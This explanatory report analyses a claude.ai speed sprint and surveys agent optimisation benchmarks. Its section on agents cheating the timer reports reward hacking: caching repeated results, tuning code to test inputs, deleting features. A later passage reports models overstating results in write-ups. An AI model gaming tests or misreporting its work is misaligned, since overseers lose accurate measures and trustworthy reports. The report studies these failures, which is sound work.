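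### How thirteen ratios become 3.1

The headline figure of "about 3x" is a geometric mean, the nth root of the product of n numbers. For example, the geometric mean of 2 and 8 is the square root of 2 × 8, which is 4. The thirteen ratios in the table multiply to about 2.4 million, and the thirteenth root of that is 3.1.

The geometric mean is a reasonable way to average ratios. Suppose one action becomes four times as fast and another takes four times as long, giving ratios of 4 and 0.25. Their ordinary mean is 2.1, as if the app had doubled in speed, but their geometric mean is 1, because the two changes cancel out. The ordinary mean of the sprint's thirteen ratios is 4.1, so the engineers chose the lower of the two averages.

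A geometric mean also gives the same weight to a proportional change in a short wait as in a long one. If the engineers had added up the thirteen times instead, the two launches would have made up half of the total on 13 August, and the four rows for sending messages only 8%. That would have given sending too little weight, because people may send dozens of messages after launching the app once.

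Still, most other ways of summarising the table give a lower figure:

| Summary | Times as fast |
|---|---|
| Geometric mean of all thirteen ratios | 3.1 |
| Geometric mean without sending a message in Cowork | 2.7 |
| All thirteen times added up, before and after | 2.6 |
| Median ratio | 2.4 |
| Geometric mean of the six Chat ratios | 2.3 |

Only five of the thirteen measurements became at least three times as fast. The difference between 3.1 and 2.7 comes entirely from the 19-fold gain in Cowork. On 13 August, sending a message took 928 milliseconds there, compared with 250 in Claude Code, the next slowest. On 27 August, it took between 48 and 64 milliseconds on all four products and platforms. The sprint seems to have removed an avoidable delay specific to Cowork. That helped people who use Cowork in the cloud, but it is little evidence of how much faster the rest of the app became.

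The geometric mean also ignores how often people do each thing. It gives sending a message in Cowork the same weight as sending one in Chat on the website, even if one is far more common. Weighting the rows by use would need traffic figures, but two invented sessions show how much the result could vary. One person opens claude.ai in a browser, loads an old conversation and sends five messages. Adding up the times in the table gives 5.5 seconds of waiting before the sprint and 1.5 after it, or 3.7 times as fast. Another person launches the desktop app, starts a new Chat conversation and sends five messages. Their total falls from 7.5 seconds to 3.9, or 1.9 times as fast, because the launch accounts for most of it. (The 75th percentile of a whole session is not exactly the sum of the percentiles of its parts, so these totals are approximate.)

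### When each timer stops

A fresh load of the website takes 0.55 seconds to reach what Wang and colleagues call a "typeable page". On 13 August, React had already started by that point, but with the static composer it may still be starting. Both figures measure the time until a user can type, so they don't necessarily show that the whole app loads 5.6 times as fast.

Someone with a new question will hardly notice the difference, because typing 50 characters takes about 15 seconds at an ordinary speed, and the rest of the app can load in that time. Another timer that stopped when the sidebar was ready to use would measure the gain for people reopening an old conversation.

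The rows for sending a message don't include the wait for Claude's answer, which is usually what people mean when they call a chatbot slow. Researchers often measure the delay before the first piece of the answer arrives, called the time to first token. Epoch AI, a research group, has studied how this delay changes in OpenAI's and Anthropic's models as the prompt gets longer.

If the first words of an answer arrived two seconds after the app sent the message, the user's total wait in Cowork would have fallen from 2.93 seconds to 2.05. That is 1.4 times as fast, compared with 19 times for sending the message alone. In Chat on the website, the wait would have fallen from 2.18 seconds to 2.06, a difference few people would notice.

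The table's thirteen measurements also leave out Claude's phone apps and Claude Code in a terminal. Qureshi describes the timings for starting a conversation as covering "web and terminal tools", but the Claude Code rows are for the desktop app.

### Tens of thousands of hours a day

Wang and colleagues estimate that the sprint saves users "tens of thousands of user-hours of waiting every day". They don't give their calculation with the estimate, but readers can work out how many people would have to use the app for it to be true.

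A fresh load of the website became about 2.5 seconds shorter. Saving 10,000 hours (36 million seconds) through fresh loads alone would take about 14 million loads a day. "Tens of thousands" of hours implies at least 20,000, or about 28 million loads a day.

The number is lower if people also save time on other actions. Suppose a user opens the website twice in a day, loads three old conversations and sends ten messages in Chat. According to the table, they would save about 5.1 seconds on launches, 2.7 on loading conversations and 1.2 on sending, or 9 seconds in total. Four million such users would save 10,000 hours a day, and eight million would save 20,000. Those user numbers are plausible for a widely used AI app.

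But multiplying the savings in the table by the number of users may give the wrong total, because the total depends on the average saving and the table shows only the 75th percentile. Most loads already took less than 3.1 seconds, so they had less time to save. If the average fresh load became only 1.25 seconds shorter, it would take twice as many loads to save the same total time. The slowest loads could raise the average, since a load that used to take 20 seconds may have become 10 seconds shorter without affecting the 75th percentile.

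Any single bug accounts for little of the saving. One fault that Claude found, according to Blanco, was half a million hidden reloads a day. If each had wasted a full 3.1 seconds, they would have taken up about 430 hours of users' time a day, around 2% of the 20,000 hours saved. Most of the saving must come from ordinary use of the app by millions of people.

The saved hours are also hard to value. The imaginary user above gains 9 seconds a day, or about 55 minutes a year, but mostly in pieces of less than three seconds, which are too short to do much with. The benefit is more likely to be that people keep their train of thought and find the app less irritating, which a total in hours doesn't measure. And someone who answers an email while the desktop app launches loses nothing if the launch takes six seconds.

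### Two Thursdays and no comparison group

The field measurements show that waits were shorter on 27 August than on 13 August. The sprint may not have caused all of the difference, because other things may also have changed in those two weeks.

Some explanations are easy to dismiss. Both dates were Thursdays, so the difference between weekdays and weekends can't be responsible. Random variation isn't a serious problem either. If a row of the table had 10,000 timings, the measured 75th percentile would nearly always lie between the true 74th and 76th percentiles, and the most-used parts of the app must produce far more timings than that. Browser updates usually have small effects on whole page loads, as the improved V8 code cache described earlier did.

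A change in who was using the app is more plausible. In late August many people come back from holiday to office computers, and many American students start a new term. A change in the mix of page loads can make the 75th percentile jump. Suppose 70 out of 100 page loads take 0.5 seconds, because the browser has saved most of the files, and the other 30 take 3 seconds. The 75th percentile is 3 seconds. If only 20 out of 100 loads are slow, the 75th percentile becomes 0.5 seconds. The website would appear six times as fast, although neither kind of load had become faster.

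Real load times don't fall into two such neat groups, so the jump would normally be smaller. A change in the mix would also have to produce similar jumps in thirteen measurements at once, including the time to send a message, which depends little on whether the browser has saved the app's files. It is hard to think of a change in Claude's users over two weeks that would do this.

Faster servers could also have helped. If Anthropic's servers were busy on 13 August and quiet on 27 August, or if another team had upgraded them in between, conversations would have loaded sooner even without the sprint. Server speed can't explain the gains in the rows for sending a message, since those times leave out the servers' part of the work. The four ratios in those rows range from 2.2 to 19, and are perhaps the best evidence in the table that the program itself became faster.

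13 August may also have been an unusually bad day. Companies tend to start work on a problem when complaints are at their worst, and some bad spells end by themselves. A chart of daily figures from July to September would make this easy to check. If waits had been stable for weeks and then dropped each time a large fix went out, the sprint would be the obvious cause.

Some possible errors would make the sprint look less successful than it was. Desktop users who had not installed the latest version by 27 August were still running older code, and their times counted in the "after" figures. The data may also leave out people who gave up on a slow page, because the timer may never finish if someone closes the tab after, say, five seconds. When the page becomes faster, people with slow connections are more likely to stay until it loads, and their times then raise the percentile.

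A comparison group would have dealt with most of these problems. The engineers could have kept a random 1% of users on the version of 13 August and timed both groups on the same day. But those users would have had a slower app for two weeks, and somebody would have had to keep the old version working as the servers changed. That would have been a lot of work with more than 3,000 changes, most of them without a feature flag.

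It takes less work to time something the sprint didn't touch, such as a page that few people open. If that page also became 10% quicker between the two dates, the engineers could assume that outside causes had shortened every wait by about 10%. Without the sprint, the fresh load would then have taken about 2,777 milliseconds instead of 3,085, and the sprint's own gain would be 5.0-fold instead of 5.6-fold. This method is exact only if outside causes affect both pages equally, which is rarely quite true.

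Outside causes might explain a good part of the smallest gain, the fall from 416 to 273 milliseconds for starting a conversation on the website, but they are very unlikely to explain one of the largest, from 928 to 48. Some evidence also doesn't depend on the two dates. For example, Claude cut the time of the routine that assembles a conversation's messages by 78%, and this routine runs whenever a user opens a conversation. It is reasonable to credit the sprint with most of the improvement and to treat the second digit of 3.1 as uncertain.

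### What remained slow

The engineers said that very long conversations, other journeys and the 95th percentile were still slow.

Long conversations load slowly because the app has more messages to fetch, assemble and display, and they can stay slow without affecting the table. If one conversation in ten is very long, those conversations fall in the slowest quarter of loads both before and after the sprint, so how slow they are hardly affects the 75th percentile. But the people who have them are likely to be Claude's heaviest users. A percentile counts loads rather than people, so the same users may get slow loads repeatedly and not see the threefold speedup.

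The other journeys make up 5% of activity, which is still two actions a day for someone who takes 40 actions in the app. They have probably improved less, because the thirteen timers don't cover them and the engineers chose the sprint's first projects to speed up the four main journeys. Some will have benefited anyway, because a page that re-renders less often leaves the browser freer to respond to any click.

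The 95th percentile is the time that one load in twenty exceeds. If slow loads occur at random, someone who loads ten conversations in a day has a 40% chance of at least one wait longer than the 95th percentile, and a 94% chance of at least one longer than the 75th. Nearly every regular user therefore has some waits longer than the ones in the table.

These slow cases are also harder to fix. Many come from old computers, poor connections or unusual accounts, and each cause may affect only a few people. A developer with a fast laptop can't easily reproduce them. Claude could work on some of them as before, for instance by building a benchmark with a 2,000-message conversation, but the effect of a bad phone connection on a train is harder to measure by counting instructions.

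At the 75th percentile, the desktop launch still took 3.3 seconds, six times as long as a fresh load of the website. Its share of the sum of the thirteen measured times rose from 34% on 13 August to 47% on 27 August. That makes it the most obvious target for further improvement.

### Reports since the sprint

The news coverage in September relied on Anthropic's figures. Pogorelec and Blanco repeat the main results and give no timings of their own. Qureshi tells readers they "might have noticed everything feels a lot snappier lately", but doesn't quote any users or report a test. He also gives the daily saving as thousands of hours, whereas Wang and colleagues estimate tens of thousands.

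No independent before-and-after test seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Outsiders would struggle to run one now, because they can no longer load the version of claude.ai from 13 August. Google's Chrome UX Report, a public collection of timings from Chrome users, could show whether page loads improved in late August, but it averages over 28 days, so improvements from a two-week sprint would appear as a gradual slope. It also doesn't time the desktop app, and it records when a page's main content appears, not when the user can type.

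Anthropic would have trouble repeating the whole comparison too, because it has since changed the products. On 17 September it announced, in a passage Willison quotes, that Cowork and chat were "merging into one Claude" over several weeks, starting with Pro and Max subscribers. Eight of the thirteen measurements are for Chat or Cowork. Once they merge, a typical conversation may include longer tasks and more steps to display, so it could load more slowly than a Chat conversation did in August even if the code is no worse. The other five measurements, two for launches and three for Claude Code, are easier to compare with later figures.

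## What other tests of AI agents had found by December 2026

Wang and colleagues claim that Claude can make anything faster once it can measure it, which goes well beyond one app. The sprint alone is weak evidence for this, because the engineers could choose what to work on and drop whatever failed. Researchers elsewhere have given agents hundreds of speed-up tasks chosen in advance and counted the failures too.

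### Matching an expert's speedup

For most of these benchmarks, researchers search the history of an open-source project for a change an expert made to speed it up. They restore the code from just before that change, ask an agent to make it faster, and compare the agent's version with the expert's, which the agent hasn't seen.

*GSO* (Shetty, Jain and colleagues, 2025) contains 102 such tasks from ten projects, including pandas, a widely used Python library for analysing data. The agent receives the code and a script that uses it, and has to make the script run faster without changing what the code does. It passes if it achieves at least 95% of the expert's speedup. If the expert made the code four times as fast, the agent has to make it at least 3.8 times as fast.

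Each task has several timing tests, and the researchers average the speedups with a harmonic mean, which gives slowdowns more weight than a geometric mean does. Suppose an agent makes one test 1,000 times as fast and another a tenth as fast. The geometric mean is 10, a large speedup, but the harmonic mean is 0.2, a slowdown. The sprint's thirteen ratios have a harmonic mean of 2.7, compared with the geometric mean of 3.1 that Wang and colleagues reported.

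In the first results, from May 2025, no model passed even 5% of the tasks on its first attempt, and GPT-4o passed none. Claude 4 kept the program working correctly in 70% of tasks but rarely made it fast enough. Agents often looked for the delay in the wrong place or made superficial changes, such as adjusting the compiler's settings. They also struggled with low-level languages such as C. With ten attempts per task, OpenAI's o4-mini passed 21% of the tasks that needed only Python but 4% of the rest. Even when given a description of the expert's solution, o4-mini passed only 5.7% of the tasks on the first attempt.

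Scores have since risen about tenfold. *GSO*, a results page from the Stanford AIMS Lab, lists scores of 4% for Claude Sonnet 4, 28% for Opus 4.5, 44% for Opus 4.7 and 40% for GPT-5.5. Opus 4.5 was the first model to reach 25%, according to a GSO update. The models on the page are all older than Opus 5.5, which was about as strong as the model in the sprint.

A 44% pass rate doesn't contradict Wang and colleagues, who claimed that Claude can make things faster, not that it can match an expert. An agent that doubles the speed of a program fails the task if the expert tripled it. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, looked at 450 tasks that ten agents had attempted. At least one agent matched or beat the expert on 384 of them, and at least one made the program faster than the original on 449.

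Counting only the best of ten attempts on each task is generous. But the sprint's engineers could do something similar by trying several fixes and merging only the good ones.

Results on another benchmark suggest that agents achieve only a fraction of the speedup that experts do. *SWE-fficiency* (Ma, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) collects 498 tasks and divides the agent's speedup on each by the expert's. An agent that makes a program 1.2 times as fast, where the expert made it five times as fast, scores 0.24. The best agent tested in the paper, running Opus 4.5, averaged 0.225. LLM Stats' *SWE-fficiency* lists a later score of 0.348, for MiniMax M3.

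Chen and colleagues found that a few very poor results account for much of the gap. SWE-fficiency also uses the harmonic mean, and in the eight agents' scores they examined, the worst ten of the 498 tasks carried 58.5% to 82.8% of the weight. Opus 4.6 beat the expert on 258 tasks, more than half, but scored only 0.155 overall. When Chen and colleagues limited the penalty for any single task, its score rose to 0.95.

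The low score suits someone who plans to release an agent's code without checking it, since one terrible change can outweigh many good ones. The higher score fits the sprint better, because Claude measured its own prototypes and engineers approved every change, so a failed attempt mostly wasted computer time.

A benchmark can also be too noisy to measure agents well. Chen and colleagues reran the experts' changes on four types of cloud machine. The expert's version was faster than the original in every run for only 48 of the 140 tasks in *SWE-Perf* (2025). The typical change in running time was 0.03%, compared with more than 50% in GSO and SWE-fficiency. One likely reason is that SWE-Perf times the projects' ordinary tests, which may hardly use the code that the expert improved.

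All these tasks are easier than the sprint in one respect, because each comes with a slow script and an expert has already shown that the code can be faster. At claude.ai, Claude first had to find which parts of a large app were slow, and some of them may have had no good fix. But the sprint has no expert solution to compare with, so nobody knows how much faster a skilled engineer could have made the same routines.

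GSO and SWE-fficiency also gave agents less time, with a limit of three hours per task, whereas Claude could work overnight during the sprint. Newer tests allow more time. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)*, a benchmark description from September 2026, lists 34 tasks, some about making software faster, with a limit of 20 hours each.

### What happens when agents get better measurements

If Wang and colleagues are right about why the sprint worked, the same model should do better with better measurements. *PerfAgent* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with GPT-5.1. After each attempt, software checked the agent's code, sent back the results and prompted the agent to continue, for up to five rounds. The table shows the percentage of tasks on which the agent matched the expert without cheating. SWE-fficiency-Lite is a random sample of 100 SWE-fficiency tasks.

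| Feedback after each attempt | GSO | SWE-fficiency-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| None (an ordinary agent, OpenHands) | 19.6% | 26% |
| Running time | 29.4% | 46% |
| Running time and test results | 20.6% | 46% |
| Running time and profile | 34.4% | 57% |
| Running time, test results and profile | 39.2% | 74% |

A profile shows where a program spends its time. Deng and colleagues made theirs by recording what the program was doing every hundredth of a second, then had a model summarise the results. Giving the agent running times alone helped a good deal, partly because the loop kept it from stopping at its first small success. Adding the profile helped further by showing the agent where to look next.

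One task was to speed up a function in NumPy, a Python library for numerical work, that replaces text in large arrays. The agent's first two attempts used shortcuts that left most of the old code in place, and made the function 1.4 and then 2.4 times as fast. The profile showed that creating a separate object for every item still took a lot of time. The agent then wrote a dedicated routine in C, which was 5.6 times as fast as the original, and refined it to 5.9 times. A fifth attempt was slightly slower, so the software kept the fourth. Profiling also helped Claude in the sprint, when Valgrind showed that a quarter of the message routine's instructions went to looking up messages.

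Full feedback helped more than extra attempts did. Deng and colleagues ran the ordinary agent five times on each GSO task and used the hidden tests to select its best result. That result matched the expert on 26.5% of tasks, at an average cost of $11.01 per task. The agent with full feedback matched the expert on 39.2% of tasks, at an average cost of $2.88.

Giving the agent instructions for using a profiler worked less well than giving it the profiler's results. With instructions alone, it matched the expert on more of the SWE-fficiency-Lite tasks than the ordinary agent did (44%), but on slightly fewer of the GSO tasks (16.7%). This supports the sprint engineers' decision to spend time on timers and benchmarks instead of just asking Claude to make the app faster.

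*HPCAgent-Bench* (Budanaz, Paleari and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on short, calculation-heavy routines from science and machine learning. The agents' code was up to five times as fast as code produced by programs that automatically spread work across processors. The agents wrote slower code when they could not check their score while working.

In the same study, 20 identical runs of one agent on one routine produced code that ranged from half the speed of the baseline to 100 times its speed. An engineer who asks only once may therefore, by bad luck, get a poor answer from an agent that can give an excellent one. Repeated attempts are worthwhile if the engineer can reliably measure which result is best.

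In *PERFOPT-Bench*, Cui, Ma and colleagues (2026) had agents write a summary, when they stopped, of what they had tried and what they would try next. A new session then continued from the summary and the improved code. In all eight trials, the second session made the program faster still, by 2% to 148%. The trials covered only two tasks, and a longer first session might have produced the same gains. Still, the result suggests that the shared notes in the sprint's Slack channel could have helped Claude continue earlier work as well as avoid repeating it.

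Fewer studies have covered web pages. In *Evaluating the Use of LLMs for Automated DOM-Level Resolution of Web Performance*, Peters, Khatoonabadi and Shihab (2026) gave nine models the HTML of 15 popular homepages and the problems that Google's testing tool Lighthouse had found in them. Each model edited the pages once, without testing its changes or revising them. GPT-4.1 removed nearly half of the problems with initial loading, responsiveness and network use, while GPT-4o-mini did badly throughout. Some models also made the pages' contents jump around more while loading.

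These models were much older than the one in the sprint, and they could edit only the HTML, while most of the sprint's known fixes were to JavaScript. The study by Peters and colleagues is therefore better evidence of the risks of editing a page without checking the result than of what Claude could do in August 2026.

### How often agents cheated the timer

An agent that has to reduce a running time can also do it by exploiting the test, as the earlier discussion of improving a proxy explained. GSO's prompt, which Epoch AI's *GSO* reproduces, explicitly instructs the agent not to: "Do not overoptimize for just the specific inputs".

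Agents often cheated anyway. Shetty and Jain (2025) had GPT-5 compare each agent's code with the expert's and vote several times on whether the agent's code was a real improvement. They tuned this detector by checking hundreds of cases themselves. On average, it classed 30% of a model's solutions as cheating. Many of these failed the ordinary tests, but in 18% of all attempts the agent cheated and still passed the tests for correct behaviour. Some cheating solutions stored the answers to repeated calls, some worked only for the kind of data in the test, and some deleted features to save time.

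Most of these tricks fell short of the expert's speedup. *hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them*, another copy of their post, reports cheating in 1–5% of attempts that met GSO's speed requirement. The demanding target therefore filtered out much of the cheating, but not all.

The timing method made a larger difference. SWE-fficiency runs each script many times in a row, so an agent can save the answer from the first run and return it in all the others. If a calculation takes one second and the test repeats it 100 times, saving the answer cuts the average to about 0.01 seconds, although the calculation itself is no faster. When Deng and colleagues gave an agent feedback based on the average, 18 of its successful solutions to 100 tasks were cheats, compared with three when they timed only the first run.

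Budanaz and colleagues hid the test data, drew new data for the final test and had a separate program do the timing. They flagged 54 of 10,633 submissions, or about 0.5%. These studies used different models and tasks, so their rates aren't directly comparable. But Deng and colleagues' experiment shows that better timing can greatly reduce cheating by the same model.

Cheating on a benchmark can be hard to distinguish from legitimate optimization. Cui and colleagues found several very large speedups in which the agent had studied how the benchmark checked its work and tailored the program to those checks. They discarded these results, but they also point out that programmers routinely tune software for the tasks it performs most often. If users keep reopening the same conversation, saving a copy on their device shortens their wait. In a benchmark that reopens one conversation 100 times, the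 same change might make the app seem faster than it is for most users.

The sprint was partly protected from such tricks because its final figures came from users' devices, where a change tailored to a lab benchmark would help little. The timers that produced those figures were still a weak point because Claude was also responsible for checking them.

### Speed fixes in open-source projects

Benchmarks measure what agents can do in a test, but not whether programmers want the results. *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* (Peng, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,130 speed-related pull requests by agents with 1,130 by people. All were for open-source projects, and the latest was from June 2026.

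| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Merged into the project | 54.4% | 73.3% |
| Gave some evidence that the change worked | 82.3% | 80.6% |
| Relied on benchmarks | 46.1% | 57.2% |
| Included a performance figure, among those that gave evidence | 50.9% | 52.4% |

Agents and people mostly used the same techniques, but project maintainers accepted the agents' work less often. The merge rates don't show whether maintainers found more faults in that work or were warier of changes from agents.

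Agents more often argued from the code alone that a change should be faster. That can be enough when a program obviously does the same work twice. But even an accurate count of the work removed can be a poor guide to the time saved, as with the sprint's 48% and 78% figures. By the end of the period, agents had caught up with people in their use of benchmarks.

People were hardly more rigorous than agents overall. In both groups, about four fifths of speed-related pull requests gave evidence for their claims, and about half of those included a performance figure. That means only about 42% of all the pull requests had one. Both groups also rarely measured side effects such as extra memory use. In the sprint, however, measurement was routine, so its results are probably better than a team could expect from giving similar work to an agent and accepting its explanations.

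Companies also use agents for maintenance that is easy to check, such as removing feature flags, which the sprint's engineers had to do too. DoorDash, an American delivery company, had agents remove old flags from its code. Of 50 results, 45 were usable, at a cost of $4.79 each. At that price, removing the sprint's nearly 200 flags would have cost less than $1,000, plus engineers' time to review the changes.

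### Can agents improve AI itself?

Agents that could improve AI models, or the way companies train them, would matter far more than agents that speed up a website, because each generation of models could help build the next one sooner. By December 2026, agents had done well on some parts of AI research that have a reliable score but not on others, which suggests that they need more than good measurement.

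The best results came from an Anthropic project in August, the month of the sprint. Agents tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), in small, openly available models. A test for each behaviour measured how often the model did it. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents reduced all ten. Their best methods worked better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

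This resembles the sprint, since people had already decided what was wrong and how to measure it. The risk is also similar. A model that scores better on a deception test may have become more honest, or may have stopped deceiving people only in the ways the test covers. A page's slowness is simpler to measure, because users' devices can record how long people actually wait.

Agents did much worse when they had to invent a training method. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch AI (2026) gave two models a problem that human researchers had recently solved with a method the models had not seen. The agents could measure their progress and spent thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew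 of the human method.

A score was therefore not enough, perhaps partly because an agent learns more slowly from training experiments than from speed tests. A training experiment uses far more computing power than counting instructions does, and its result can vary by chance, so the same amount of computing power allows fewer useful attempts.

The other likely reason is that the task needed a new idea, whereas most of the sprint's known fixes used established techniques, such as loading data earlier or skipping repeated work. Claude found where these techniques applied and carried them out quickly. Many small fixes can add up to a threefold speedup, but many small adjustments to a training method may never lead to a fundamentally better one.

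Much of AI research is more routine than inventing a method. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates how often OpenAI's agents completed such work without help. In October, they succeeded on 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate ranged from 79% to 25% depending on the type of work, with monitoring training runs the highest and writing the code that serves models to users the lowest.

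The 25% is surprising because code that serves models is similar in some ways to what Claude worked on in August. One of its main purposes is to deliver answers quickly, and engineers can time it. But it also has to coordinate many expensive chips, and an agent may not be able to test it properly on a small scale. The web app's slow routines were easier to isolate.

Success also means something different in the two cases. OpenAI counted only tasks that agents finished unaided. Engineers helped Claude throughout the sprint, and Wang and colleagues' count of 3,000 merged changes leaves out Claude's failures. An agent that succeeds 46%, or even 25%, of the time can be very useful if failed attempts use few resources and someone can quickly recognise them.

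METR's report of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, is the most favourable to Wang and colleagues' claim. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people it had tested. METR also estimates the longest task a model can complete at least half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In March 2025 the limit was about an hour. By November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and METR estimated that the limit was doubling about every 3.6 months.

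METR reported that models were also improving at tasks that are hard to score, which suggests that agents' abilities don't depend only on how easily their work can be measured. But if a team can't score the work, it can't leave an agent to try hundreds of versions and keep the best, so a person has to judge more of the results.

### Where the sprint fits

The sprint changed the program between the user and the model, not the model or its training, so the benefit to AI research is small. Based on the times measured in August, an Anthropic researcher who opens 20 Claude Code sessions and sends 200 messages a day in the desktop app would save about 49 seconds, or less than 0.2% of an eight-hour day.

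The method could have a larger effect if engineers applied it to the software that trains models. If a training program ran three times as fast on the same chips, researchers could run three times as many experiments. As with the web app, an agent can measure how long the program takes, and engineers can check whether a faster version produces the same results. In Anthropic's tests, Claude had already sped up a small training program by much more than threefold.

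But it is harder to make software three times faster when experts have already tuned it. In Cui and colleagues' benchmark, agents made deliberately slow code three to ten times as fast on average. GSO uses code from mature projects, where the typical expert improvement is only 2.4-fold, and agents often fail to match it. Claude.ai still had half a million unnoticed reloads a day and a page that froze because of an em dash. AI companies spend so much on computing power that they have probably already removed most faults this serious and this easy to fix from their main training programs.
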